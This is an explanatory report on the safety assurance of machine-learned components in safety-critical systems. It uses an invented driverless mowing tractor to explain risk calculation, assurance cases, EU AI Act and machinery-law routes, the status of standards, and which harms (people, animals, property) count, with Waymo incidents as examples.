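# Assurance of AI in safety-critical systems and how acceptable risk levels are set

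## Hazards, risk and assurance cases: the basic ideas

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the brakes of a car, the flight controls of an aircraft or the shutdown system of a reactor. Safety assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that the risk from such a system is low enough for it to enter and remain in service. Engineers developed their methods for mechanical parts, then for electronics, then for software that programmers write line by line. Makers now also use machine-learned (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, for tasks such as finding pedestrians in camera images. The older methods fit these components badly. No method can settle by itself how low the risk must be, so people have to decide that, after first deciding which kinds of damage count.

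### The tractor example

Suppose a driverless tractor mows a hillside field. A public footpath crosses the field, so walkers, children and dogs can appear at any time. Sheep graze beyond a wire fence and sometimes get through it. A camera on the roof feeds an ML component, the detector, which marks people and animals in each picture. The control software slows, steers or stops the tractor based on those marks. The tractor also has a separate stop device that contains no AI. It consists of a laser scanner at knee height on the front and a relay that cuts the drive and applies the brakes when the scanner registers anything solid within six metres. The tractor is invented, and all numbers given for it are illustrative.

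Real machines have had much the same layout. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an autonomous tractor on which a horizontal lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, tripped a relay in the safety circuit. Stereo cameras also detected obstacles. The tractor had blind spots under its forward sensors and to its sides and rear. On another machine, a downward-angled lidar detected people standing upright, but it remained unclear whether it would detect someone who was tying a shoelace or had fallen.

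### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This includes a broken leg, a flattened fence and the death of a farm animal, which is at least damage to property. Some standards are narrower and count only harm to human health.

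A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as the tractor moving towards a walker whom the detector has missed. The hazard exists even if nobody gets hurt. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

Suppose a walker steps into the tractor's path 100 times a year, the detector misses one walker in 1,000, and half of those it misses get out of the way. The tractor would then hit 100 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05 walkers a year, or one every 20 years, and a strike by several tonnes of machinery may well kill. If the stop device is added and fails in one of every hundred such cases, the rate drops to 0.0005 strikes a year, or one every 2,000 years. The risk that remains after the protective measures is called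 the residual risk.

The second sum holds only if whatever defeats the detector leaves the stop device unaffected. Suppose that one in ten of the missed walkers has fallen and is lying in the grass, where the scanner's beam passes over them and they cannot jump clear. These people alone account for 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01 strikes a year, or one a century, which is twenty times the original total. Calculations of this kind are still worth doing early, when the design can change. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot, its sensors and the people nearby, and uses the model to compare a more expensive detection system with a more elaborate warning system.

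No measure removes all risk, so safety in this field means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in return for a benefit, provided somebody controls it and keeps it under review. ISO/IEC tie its level to "the current values of society". They also advise against using "safe" as a label, because the public tends to take the word as a promise of no risk, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

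They also rank the ways of reducing risk. Inherently safe design, such as making a tractor lighter and slower, comes first. Guards and protective devices come second because they can fail, and information for users comes last because people may not follow it and bystanders, such as walkers on a public footpath, will not have read it. But inherently safe design can make a machine less useful. Adler and Klaes (2022) observe in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that limiting a robot's speed and force lowers its performance all the time, whereas a protective measure can slow it only when a person is near. Such a measure has to recognise people, which is how ML comes to be used in a safety-critical part of the machine.

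A safety function keeps risk down, so risk rises again if it fails. Adler and Klaes give the example of a light barrier that triggers a shutdown. The tractor's stop device performs a safety function, and so does the detector once anyone relies on its one-in-1,000 miss rate in a calculation like the one above. Standards assign these functions integrity levels according to how much depends on them.

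All of these figures hold only within the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. For the tractor, that might be this field in daylight, without fog or snow, at no more than 8 km/h and with the grass below knee height (otherwise the scanner would stop for grass). Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, point out that a farm machine's domain has to cover the work as well as the driving, and that soil, crop, growth stage and natural obstacles all vary widely. They also describe an important choice about how to read the written domain. If it does not mention fog, a restrictive reading excludes fog and a permissive reading includes it.

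In April 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless cars in the United States, had to shrink the domain in which its cars operate. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding while it worked on a final fix.

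### Random and systematic failure

The relay in the stop device will eventually wear out. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls this a random hardware failure and attributes it to the physical degradation of parts. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, summarises it as "your kit breaks". Nobody knows when a particular relay will fail, but a maker with records of thousands of them knows the failure rate quite well. Adding a second relay helps because two sound relays seldom wear out in the same hour.

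Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. If the scanner's software discards its readings whenever low sun strikes the lens, for example, every tractor of that model will fail when it drives west on a clear evening. A replacement or spare scanner of the same type will have the same fault. Adler and Klaes note that functional safety standards treat all software faults as systematic and apply their numerical failure targets only to random hardware faults.

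A Waymo software release in August 2025 introduced such a fault. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of others on the road, and as a result cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. Waymo counted twelve citations and no collisions before and during the repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that seven Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May 2026. Seven relays would be very unlikely to wear out on the same day, but cars that share a design fault can all fail when they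 meet the same roadworks.

Systematic faults cause failures at some rate because the conditions that trigger them occur at some rate. But that rate depends on the field and the season as much as on the machine. A fault triggered by low sun, for example, causes no failures in a cloudy week. IEC 61508 therefore treats systematic failure rates as something engineers cannot accurately predict.

### Tracing requirements to code

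Software does not wear out, so assuring it means looking for design faults, conventionally by tracing each requirement through to code and tests. For example, the tractor must brake when the scanner registers an object within six metres. An engineer turns this requirement into a specification for the stop device, a programmer implements the specification in a few lines of code, and a tester writes a test for those lines. A reviewer can then check the chain in both directions, looking for unfulfilled requirements and code that serves no requirement. This works for the stop device because its whole program might fit on two pages.

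For the detector, the chain of requirements breaks at an early step. The requirement might be to detect every person within twenty metres, and the next step should define a person in terms of the camera's output. But one high-definition frame holds over six million numbers, and nobody can write a rule that separates frames with a person in them from frames without. If someone could, the maker would have had little reason to use ML. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as part of the wider problem that people can only partly define the goals of autonomous systems, whereas a human driver fills in the gaps without noticing.

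Data takes the place of the missing specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure formally. The developers collect a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a picture and each y is its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, and they look for a function h that approximates f by adjusting the model's parameters until a measure of error, the loss, is small. They hope that h also works on pictures outside the set. A reviewer who traces the requirement downwards therefore arrives at a collection of pictures, and has no faulty line of code to find if hardly any of them show a person crouching.

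Reading the finished model does not help much either, because the code that runs it can be flawless and the detector can still miss a child. Judging by the failures that Paterson and colleagues describe for a road-sign detector, the tractor's detector could miss a walker, put the walker on the wrong side of the fence, or label a crouching child as a sheep. These kinds of error are easy to list, but it is much harder to predict which pictures will cause which error. The errors are also frequent by the standards of safety engineering. In 2022 Adler and Klaes put the usual misclassification rate on common tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, while the strictest integrity level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

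*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) identifies differences between training data and operating data as a frequent trigger of ML failures. For example, a detector trained on summer photographs encounters frost, long shadows and walkers in heavy coats when winter comes. The one-in-1,000 miss rate then no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the software.

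Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the older practice still applies. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against borrowing hardware techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. Those techniques assume that parts fail randomly at known rates. McDermid and colleagues keep the same analysis in their method, using it to work out how a missed detection would affect the rest of the system. The two positions are closer than they seem, because engineers can analyze what happens if the detector misses a pedestrian without knowing how often it will.

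Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that ordinary software has seldom met the ideal of proven correctness, since much of what users need never reaches the written requirements. Shaw gives the example of the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a flawed configuration file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its code months earlier and regarded the new file as only data. Shaw still considers the uncertainty arising from modern AI's statistical basis different in kind from those software engineers already knew.

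### Assurance cases

If following the rulebook no longer shows that a system is safe enough, the maker has to give reasons for believing that it is. An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim and states its assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. The tractor's top claim might be that, while mowing this field within its design domain, it will strike a person less than once in 1,000 years. The argument would support this with smaller claims about the detector's miss rate, the stop device, and the absence of anything that defeats both at once. Test results and relay records would support the first two. The third is false, as the fallen walker shows, but a critical reader can challenge it because it is written down. Cases can also build on one another. In an example from Adler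 and Klaes, a component that finds workers by infrared camera comes with the assumption that body heat shows through their clothes, and whoever installs it has to make sure that it does.

British safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, though Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the idea to nuclear plants and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 workers in 1974, a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976, and a European directive on major accident hazards followed. In July 1988, explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people according to HSE's *Our History Timeline*. Zotov's *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (2021) reports that Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that complying with detailed prescriptive regulations had not been enough to ensure safety. Barrell, head of the new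 offshore regulator, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that onshore operators only had to supply certain information, whereas offshore operators would have to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and the regulator would have to accept or refuse the demonstration. Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016) and found that safety cases were accepted good practice. They also reported criticism that the cases can become box-ticking exercises, and a lack of evidence that they work as a regulatory tool.

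### Who decides what

Several parties share the decisions. The most contested decision is the choice of risk acceptance criterion, which determines whether a residual risk is acceptable. In some fields the law or the regulator sets this criterion, in others a standard does, and in others the maker has to propose one and defend it.

- The legislator decides which harms the law counts, what duties the maker has, and whether a driverless tractor needs a permit or only its maker's own declaration.
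- The regulator turns the law into goals and guidance, and can withhold or withdraw permission to operate where the law requires permission.
- The standards body fixes definitions and methods. It also chooses, as ISO/IEC put it to their drafters, between assessing the known hazards of a product itself and leaving that assessment to the maker.
- The maker draws the boundaries of the design domain, identifies the hazards, chooses the protective measures, judges the residual risk against the criterion and writes the assurance case.
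- The independent assessor, where there is one, decides whether the argument and the evidence stand up to challenge.

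## Finding the laws and standards that apply

To find the rules that apply, a maker should start with the product and the country of sale, then consider whether the product contains AI. Legislators regulated cars, machines and reactors long before anyone put ML components into them, so a component that detects people is subject to different rules in a car than in a factory machine.

### Three routes to admission

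Under prior approval, an authority examines the product before anyone may sell or use it. The maker submits an application describing the product type, then agrees with the authority on which requirements apply and how to show compliance with each. The maker then submits test reports and analyses, and usually a specimen for testing. The certificate covers the type, and every later unit must match that type.

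Under a declaration of conformity, the maker judges whether its own product meets the requirements. It assesses the risks and compiles a technical file with drawings, calculations, test results and a list of the standards it used. Then it signs the declaration and puts a mark on the product, such as the CE mark in the EU. Inspectors can demand the file after the product is sold, but no authority sees it before then. For products that legislators consider riskier, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body in EU law, must also examine the design or audit the maker's quality system.

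Where permission depends on a safety case, the operator submits a case for a particular plant, and the regulator challenges it before granting or refusing permission. The case is specific to that plant, so the operator has to revise it when the plant changes.

| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Prior approval of the vehicle type | Prior approval of the type; the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation for self-driving | Maker certifies its own vehicles against federal standards; some states demand permits for driverless operation |
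| Aircraft | Prior approval by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Prior approval by the Civil Aviation Authority | Prior approval by the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Medical devices | Declaration, with a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices | Declaration, with an approved body for all but the lowest-risk devices | Prior clearance or approval by the Food and Drug Administration for most devices above the lowest risk class |
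| Machinery | Declaration, with a notified body for certain listed products | Declaration | No general federal approval before sale; safety duties fall on employers |
| Nuclear plant | Licence from the national regulator, based on the operator's demonstration of safety | Licence and further permissions, based on a safety case | Licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, based on a safety analysis report |

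Some rules combine these routes. For example, the UN's 2026 rules on automated driving make a safety case part of type approval. What an applicant must show to get prior approval also varies. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's most common procedure for medical devices, a manufacturer must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, whereas an aircraft maker must show compliance with each requirement.

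The regulatory process for nuclear plant is long established, but nobody has much experience of applying it to an ML component. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, describes the preparations so far. In 2023 the regulator helped fund a "regulatory sandbox", a trial for which Adelard developed example safety, security and environment cases. In September 2024 the regulator published a joint paper on nuclear AI with its Canadian and American counterparts. Adelard mostly assumes that components stop learning before they enter service. A safety case for one that kept learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers usually infeasible. EU machinery law also treats components that keep learning differently from those that do not.

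### The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. An ML component that controls the dose in an infusion pump would normally meet both conditions, since a notified body has to assess such a pump. AI can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of these uses.

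*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting duties of the provider, the Act's word for whoever develops the system. The provider must manage risks over the whole life cycle, control the quality of its data, and keep documentation and logs. It must inform the system's users, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act contains no figure for acceptable risk. Further articles require a quality management system, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

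How these duties apply to a maker depends on whether its product law is listed in Section A or Section B of Annex I. For Section A, which includes medical devices, lifts and toys, the duties apply directly alongside the product law. For Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and farm tractors, the European Commission must instead take the duties into account when it writes rules under the product law.

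The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, often called stand-alone systems. For AI embedded in Annex I products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves solely for convenience, efficiency, performance or user assistance no longer counts. But the next paragraph of the law still includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Suppose the tractor had a learned route planner meant to save fuel. It would fall outside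 the definition if a failure could only waste diesel, but it would be a safety component if a failure could send the tractor down a bank onto the footpath. So the narrowing probably helps makers less than it first appears to, and they still need a hazard analysis to find out whether it helps them.

Machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. For the products left in Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers don't have to do the same work twice.

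A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can also go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining an ML component may count as such a change, so a maker that retrains its detector every winter could lose this protection.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

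The AI Act and the product laws set goals but leave out test methods and thresholds, which standards are supposed to supply. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard. They circulate a draft for public enquiry, and their national members vote on it. The result becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect only once the Commission has accepted it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

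If a maker follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. This is called the presumption of conformity. The standard is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't use it has to show compliance another way, and for some products it then also needs a notified body.

EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act, covers quality management, the subject of the Act's Article 17. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the enquiry on the draft ended in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October.

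The standards bodies had already tried to develop standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, with any comments left for the next version. This saves time, but it means a standard can be published with known objections unresolved, and it doesn't help a draft that fails its enquiry.

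By the summer of 2026, makers faced duties with hardly any agreed way to fulfil them. The European Parliament and Council gave the missing standards as a reason for the delay, arguing that applying the duties on time would have raised costs without justification. They also said that national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, so a complete set of standards would not have solved the whole problem.

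Much of the law's practical content is in standards, so people also argue about who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission because it was concerned about transparency and inclusiveness in how the AI standards were made. Wolny and colleagues, who include staff of two German federal authorities, raise the more technical concern that neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation contains a structured argument for why a product that meets all its requirements would be safe. The presumption of conformity is therefore a presumption that a product complies with the law, and showing that the product is safe still requires an argument.

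### Standards for AI in safety-critical systems

Several documents deal specifically with AI and safety, but as of early December 2026 none of those in the table below gives a presumption of conformity with EU law.

The broadest document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that controls equipment kept safe by a conventional safety function, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The tractor combines the first two because it relies on both its detector and a stop device that doesn't use AI. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risk factors and methods but doesn't set requirements.

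The TS 22440 series is to follow it as a technical specification. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the whole series as under development.

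The European draft on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is the most relevant document for anyone seeking a risk limit. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, explains that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the draft specifies no acceptable levels. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. For aircraft, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European aviation working group, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027.

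| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes risk factors and methods for AI in and around safety functions, in any industry | Available since January 2024; contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Follows up TR 5469 as a technical specification | In development; Part 3 reached committee draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Helps makers of road vehicles argue that an AI component brings no unreasonable risk | Available since 2024; voluntary |
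| UL 4600 | Helps assessors check that the safety case for an autonomous product is complete and well formed; focuses on road vehicles | Available since 2020, with later revisions; voluntary |
| prEN 18228 | Sets out risk management for AI systems in support of the AI Act | Draft; public enquiry began in May 2026; not harmonised |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Covers the development and assurance of aircraft and ground equipment that contains ML | Draft; EUROCAE aims for the end of 2026 |

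Wolny and colleagues explain that a carmaker can use ISO/PAS 8800 to build the part of the safety case that covers the AI, and an assessor can then use UL 4600 to examine the whole case.

### The tractor maker's route

The tractor's maker first has to find out whether the machine is legally a tractor. EU Regulation 167/2013 requires type approval for farm tractors, which it defines as vehicles with a design speed of at least 6 km/h whose main function lies in their pulling power. The example machine reaches 8 km/h, but its mowing deck is built in and it pulls nothing. If the approval authority confirms in writing that it is a self-propelled mower, it counts as machinery, and the maker can in principle place it on the market under its own declaration.

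If the first sale is in March 2027, the machine falls under the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work inside an enclosed zone or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The maker cannot enclose this field because a public footpath crosses it, so the machine must carry detection devices.

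The next step is to check whether a notified body must take part in assessing the detector. One must always take part when a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues take this to mean only systems that keep learning in use. The tractor's detector stops learning before it leaves the factory, so on their reading this rule doesn't apply to it. It may still fall under another entry in the Regulation, for protective devices that detect the presence of people. The maker of such a device can do without a notified body only if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the device. No such standard exists yet for learned detectors, so the maker should plan for a notified body.

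That answer also affects whether the detector is high-risk, because Article 6(1) still decides this for machinery. Wolny and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a detector could drop out of the high-risk class once a suitable harmonised standard was published, because it would no longer need third-party assessment. This would be odd, because the detector would be no less dangerous. A recital in the 2026 amendment makes their conclusion less certain. It describes makers who embed high-risk AI in a product and still use harmonised standards instead of a notified body, so a standard might remove the need for a third party without changing the classification. However, the recital concerns Section A products, and machinery has just left Section A, so it may not apply to the detector.

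If the detector is high-risk, the new AI requirements will apply to it by 2 August 2028, about 17 months after the first sale. Until then, the maker must meet only the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, which already oblige it to assess every foreseeable risk, including the risk that the detector misses a walker. After that, the maker may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until there are standards specific to machinery.

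The maker might hope to avoid all this by calling the detector a convenience feature and leaving safety to the laser scanner. That would work if the scanner stopped the tractor for everyone. But it misses the fallen walker, so the detector remains a safety component. A second scanner mounted lower down might change the legal position as well as the risk. (A radio link raises no such difficulty. If the tractor needed a third-party assessment only because its modem might disturb other users of the spectrum, the amended Act would not count it.)

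The maker can start the engineering work with ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines, and ISO 25119, on the safety-related control systems of farm machinery. ISO 18497 specifically covers partially automated and autonomous farm machines, and its 2024 edition has separate parts on design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones, and verification. The maker has to check whether the Official Journal cites each standard under the Machinery Regulation, and for which requirements. None of this requires the maker to write an assurance case. Wolny and colleagues find that such cases are rare in machinery manufacturing and know of no detailed published example for AI in a machine, but they recommend them because the requirements leave so much unspecified.

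National rules also apply, and they often bind the farmer more than the maker. Britain has a code of practice, BS 8646, for using autonomous machines in agriculture and horticulture. British employers also owe a duty of care to members of the public, such as walkers on a footpath. Australian industry bodies have issued a code for autonomous field machinery. California's workplace rules have long required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment, so a driverless tractor can violate them even though it needs no federal approval. Road law applies too if the tractor has to cross a lane to reach the next field.

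### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is probably treating a management-system certificate as proof that a product is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 is a popular standard for managing AI, and a European edition came out in March 2026. Its scope is a management system "within the context of an organization" (ISO/IEC, 2026), so an auditor can certify that the tractor maker reviews its risks every quarter without learning how often the detector misses a child. The European edition doesn't help with the AI Act either, since ETUC report that it is not intended to become a harmonised standard. EN 18286 is harmonised, but it too covers only quality management, and its presumption of conformity does not extend to the detector's accuracy.

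People also misread the status of documents. "EN" before a number means the European standards bodies have adopted the text, and "prEN" means they are still working on it. Neither prefix means that the Commission has cited it. A maker that claims to comply with TR 5469 has misunderstood it, because the report contains no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 may contain useful methods for the tractor, but it was written for road vehicles, and following it creates no presumption of conformity under machinery law.

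Guides written before July 2026 are also out of date, because they place machinery under the direct requirements of the AI Act. One example is the flow chart in which Wolny and colleagues trace a person detector through the two laws. A maker that has heard about the change may wrongly conclude that machinery is now exempt from AI rules, but the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation.

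## Deciding which harms count: people, animals and property

Once the tractor's maker knows which rules apply, it has to list the harms its risk assessment will cover, normally starting from ISO 12100. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and excludes risks to domestic animals, property and the environment. The 2010 edition has the same exclusion. In the draft, a "hazardous situation" also requires a person to be exposed to the hazard. A tractor heading for a sheep in a field with no people therefore creates no hazardous situation, and a maker could comply with the standard even if its detector were trained to ignore sheep.

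That detector would still break the law, because the EU Machinery Regulation also protects domestic animals and property where appropriate, and its detection requirement covers the sheep. Following ISO 12100 doesn't show compliance with that requirement, so the maker has to address the risk to sheep separately. The maker can use the same process to do this, since it works equally well for animals, property and the environment, according to ISO's draft.

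### Definitions of harm compared

Carmakers use a similarly narrow definition of harm. ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, is adapted from IEC 61508, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). IEC 61508 counts damage to property and the environment as harm, but ISO 26262 counts only "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", as quoted in *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard.

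Whether property damage counts as harm changes how much work a fault requires. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the severity of each hazardous event from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They set the integrity level by combining that rating with how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. If an event can clearly cause only material damage, they may rate it S0, and it then needs no integrity level. A parking function that sometimes scrapes a gatepost at walking pace could fall into this class, but IEC 61508's definition of harm includes such damage, so someone has to assess it.

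ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines harm broadly enough to include damage to property. If the battery of an infusion pump could set fire to a carpet, the manufacturer has to assess that risk even if the fire would injure nobody. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, also includes property damage and sets monetary thresholds for it.

| Document | Field | Harms it covers | A dead sheep |
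|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | All safety standards | Injury or damage to people's health; damage to property or the environment | Counts as property |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems | Much the same | Counts as property |
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | The same as Guide 51 | Counts as property |
| MIL-STD-882E | Military systems | Death, injury, illness, loss of equipment or property, environmental damage | Counts at its price |
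| ISO 26262 | Road vehicle electronics | Injury or damage to people's health | Does not count |
| ISO 12100 | Machinery | Injury or damage to people's health | Expressly excluded |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | AI systems under the EU AI Act | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Counts if it can affect people |

The AI Act uses different lists of harms for different purposes. Its definition of a safety component covers property as well as people, whereas its duty to manage risks covers health, safety and fundamental rights. Its definition of a "serious incident" is broader still and includes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

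The draft standard prEN 18228, in the sample that iTeh Standards provide, repeats this definition of a serious incident. But its introduction brings in damage to property or the environment only where such damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a system covered by the Act killed thirty sheep in one night. Its provider might have to report serious harm to property after leaving sheep out of its risk assessment altogether. A lawyer could reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, which would bring the farmer's flock back in, but a provider would be unwise to rely on either reading. (Machinery law will contain the reporting duty only if the European Commission writes it in, so the tractor's position is still open.)

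### Where animals appear

Most of the broad definitions include the sheep only because somebody owns it. The severity of the harm is then the sheep's price, say £150, whether it dies at once or lies injured until morning. Under German civil law, animals are not things, but the rules for things apply to them unless another law provides otherwise. None of the definitions in the table mentions an animal's suffering as a harm in itself.

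Wild animals have no owner, so they can count only as part of the environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* that in spring 2026 an Avride self-driving car killed a duck nesting near a lake in Austin, Texas, and drove on. Engineers would hardly call the death of one duck environmental damage, but Avride kept its cars off the roads around the lake for a time, as a company might after a near miss with a person. The tractor's maker has a similar problem with roe deer fawns, which are neither property nor domestic animals and lie still in the grass when a mower approaches.

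Animals also cause accidents. Collisions with them kill roughly 200 people a year in the United States, and most of these deaths involve deer and other large animals. Even a standard that covers only harm to people therefore requires a carmaker to consider deer, which can come through the windscreen. A cat doesn't pose that danger, so under such a standard it matters mainly because braking or swerving for it is dangerous when another car is close behind.

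Under British road law, a driver must stop and give their details after an accident that injures a horse, cattle, an ass, a mule, a sheep, a pig, a goat or a dog. Parliament seems to have listed farm and working animals. It left out cats, although there is little reason to think that a cat suffers less than a dog.

### The San Francisco cat

On the night of 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Three days later, Waymo said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, that the cat had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds. Footage from the shop's camera, which Mission Local obtained in December, shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds while a woman crouches by the front wheel and tries to get it out.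 She steps back, and the car drives off within seconds. Waymo said it had not mentioned the woman because it did not want her to feel blamed, but this does not explain why it said the cat had "darted".

Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that these cars lose track of whatever goes underneath them, "human or animal", whereas a driver would have known that the cat was still there. Outsiders can't check this explanation, because Waymo did not respond to Mission Local's request for the onboard video. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's rival in the city, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Because people can also end up under a car, a maker that counts only injuries to people still has a good reason to investigate a cat's death.

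California's Department of Motor Vehicles took no action over the cat, but this had little to do with the victim being an animal. The department told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that its rules did not require a crash report. Waymo said those rules covered only test drives, while most of its driving in California was commercial. The company also filed no state report on a six-car collision in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog, but it did report hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner. The federal road-safety regulator's database includes the collision with the cat. When The Frisc investigated in early 2026, the state was rewriting its rules to make companies report incidents under every type of permit.

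Local politicians wanted local control over driverless cars as well as better reporting. On 4 November Jackie Fielder, the district's representative on the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on driverless cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). The city could not act alone because companies need permits from two state agencies but no approval from a city or county (KQED, 2025). Industry experts told Mission Local that county-by-county rules would be unwieldy. The Board had already backed local control twenty months before the cat, KitKat, died, when its *Resolution supporting California State Senate Bill No. 915* (2024) passed with eleven votes in favour.

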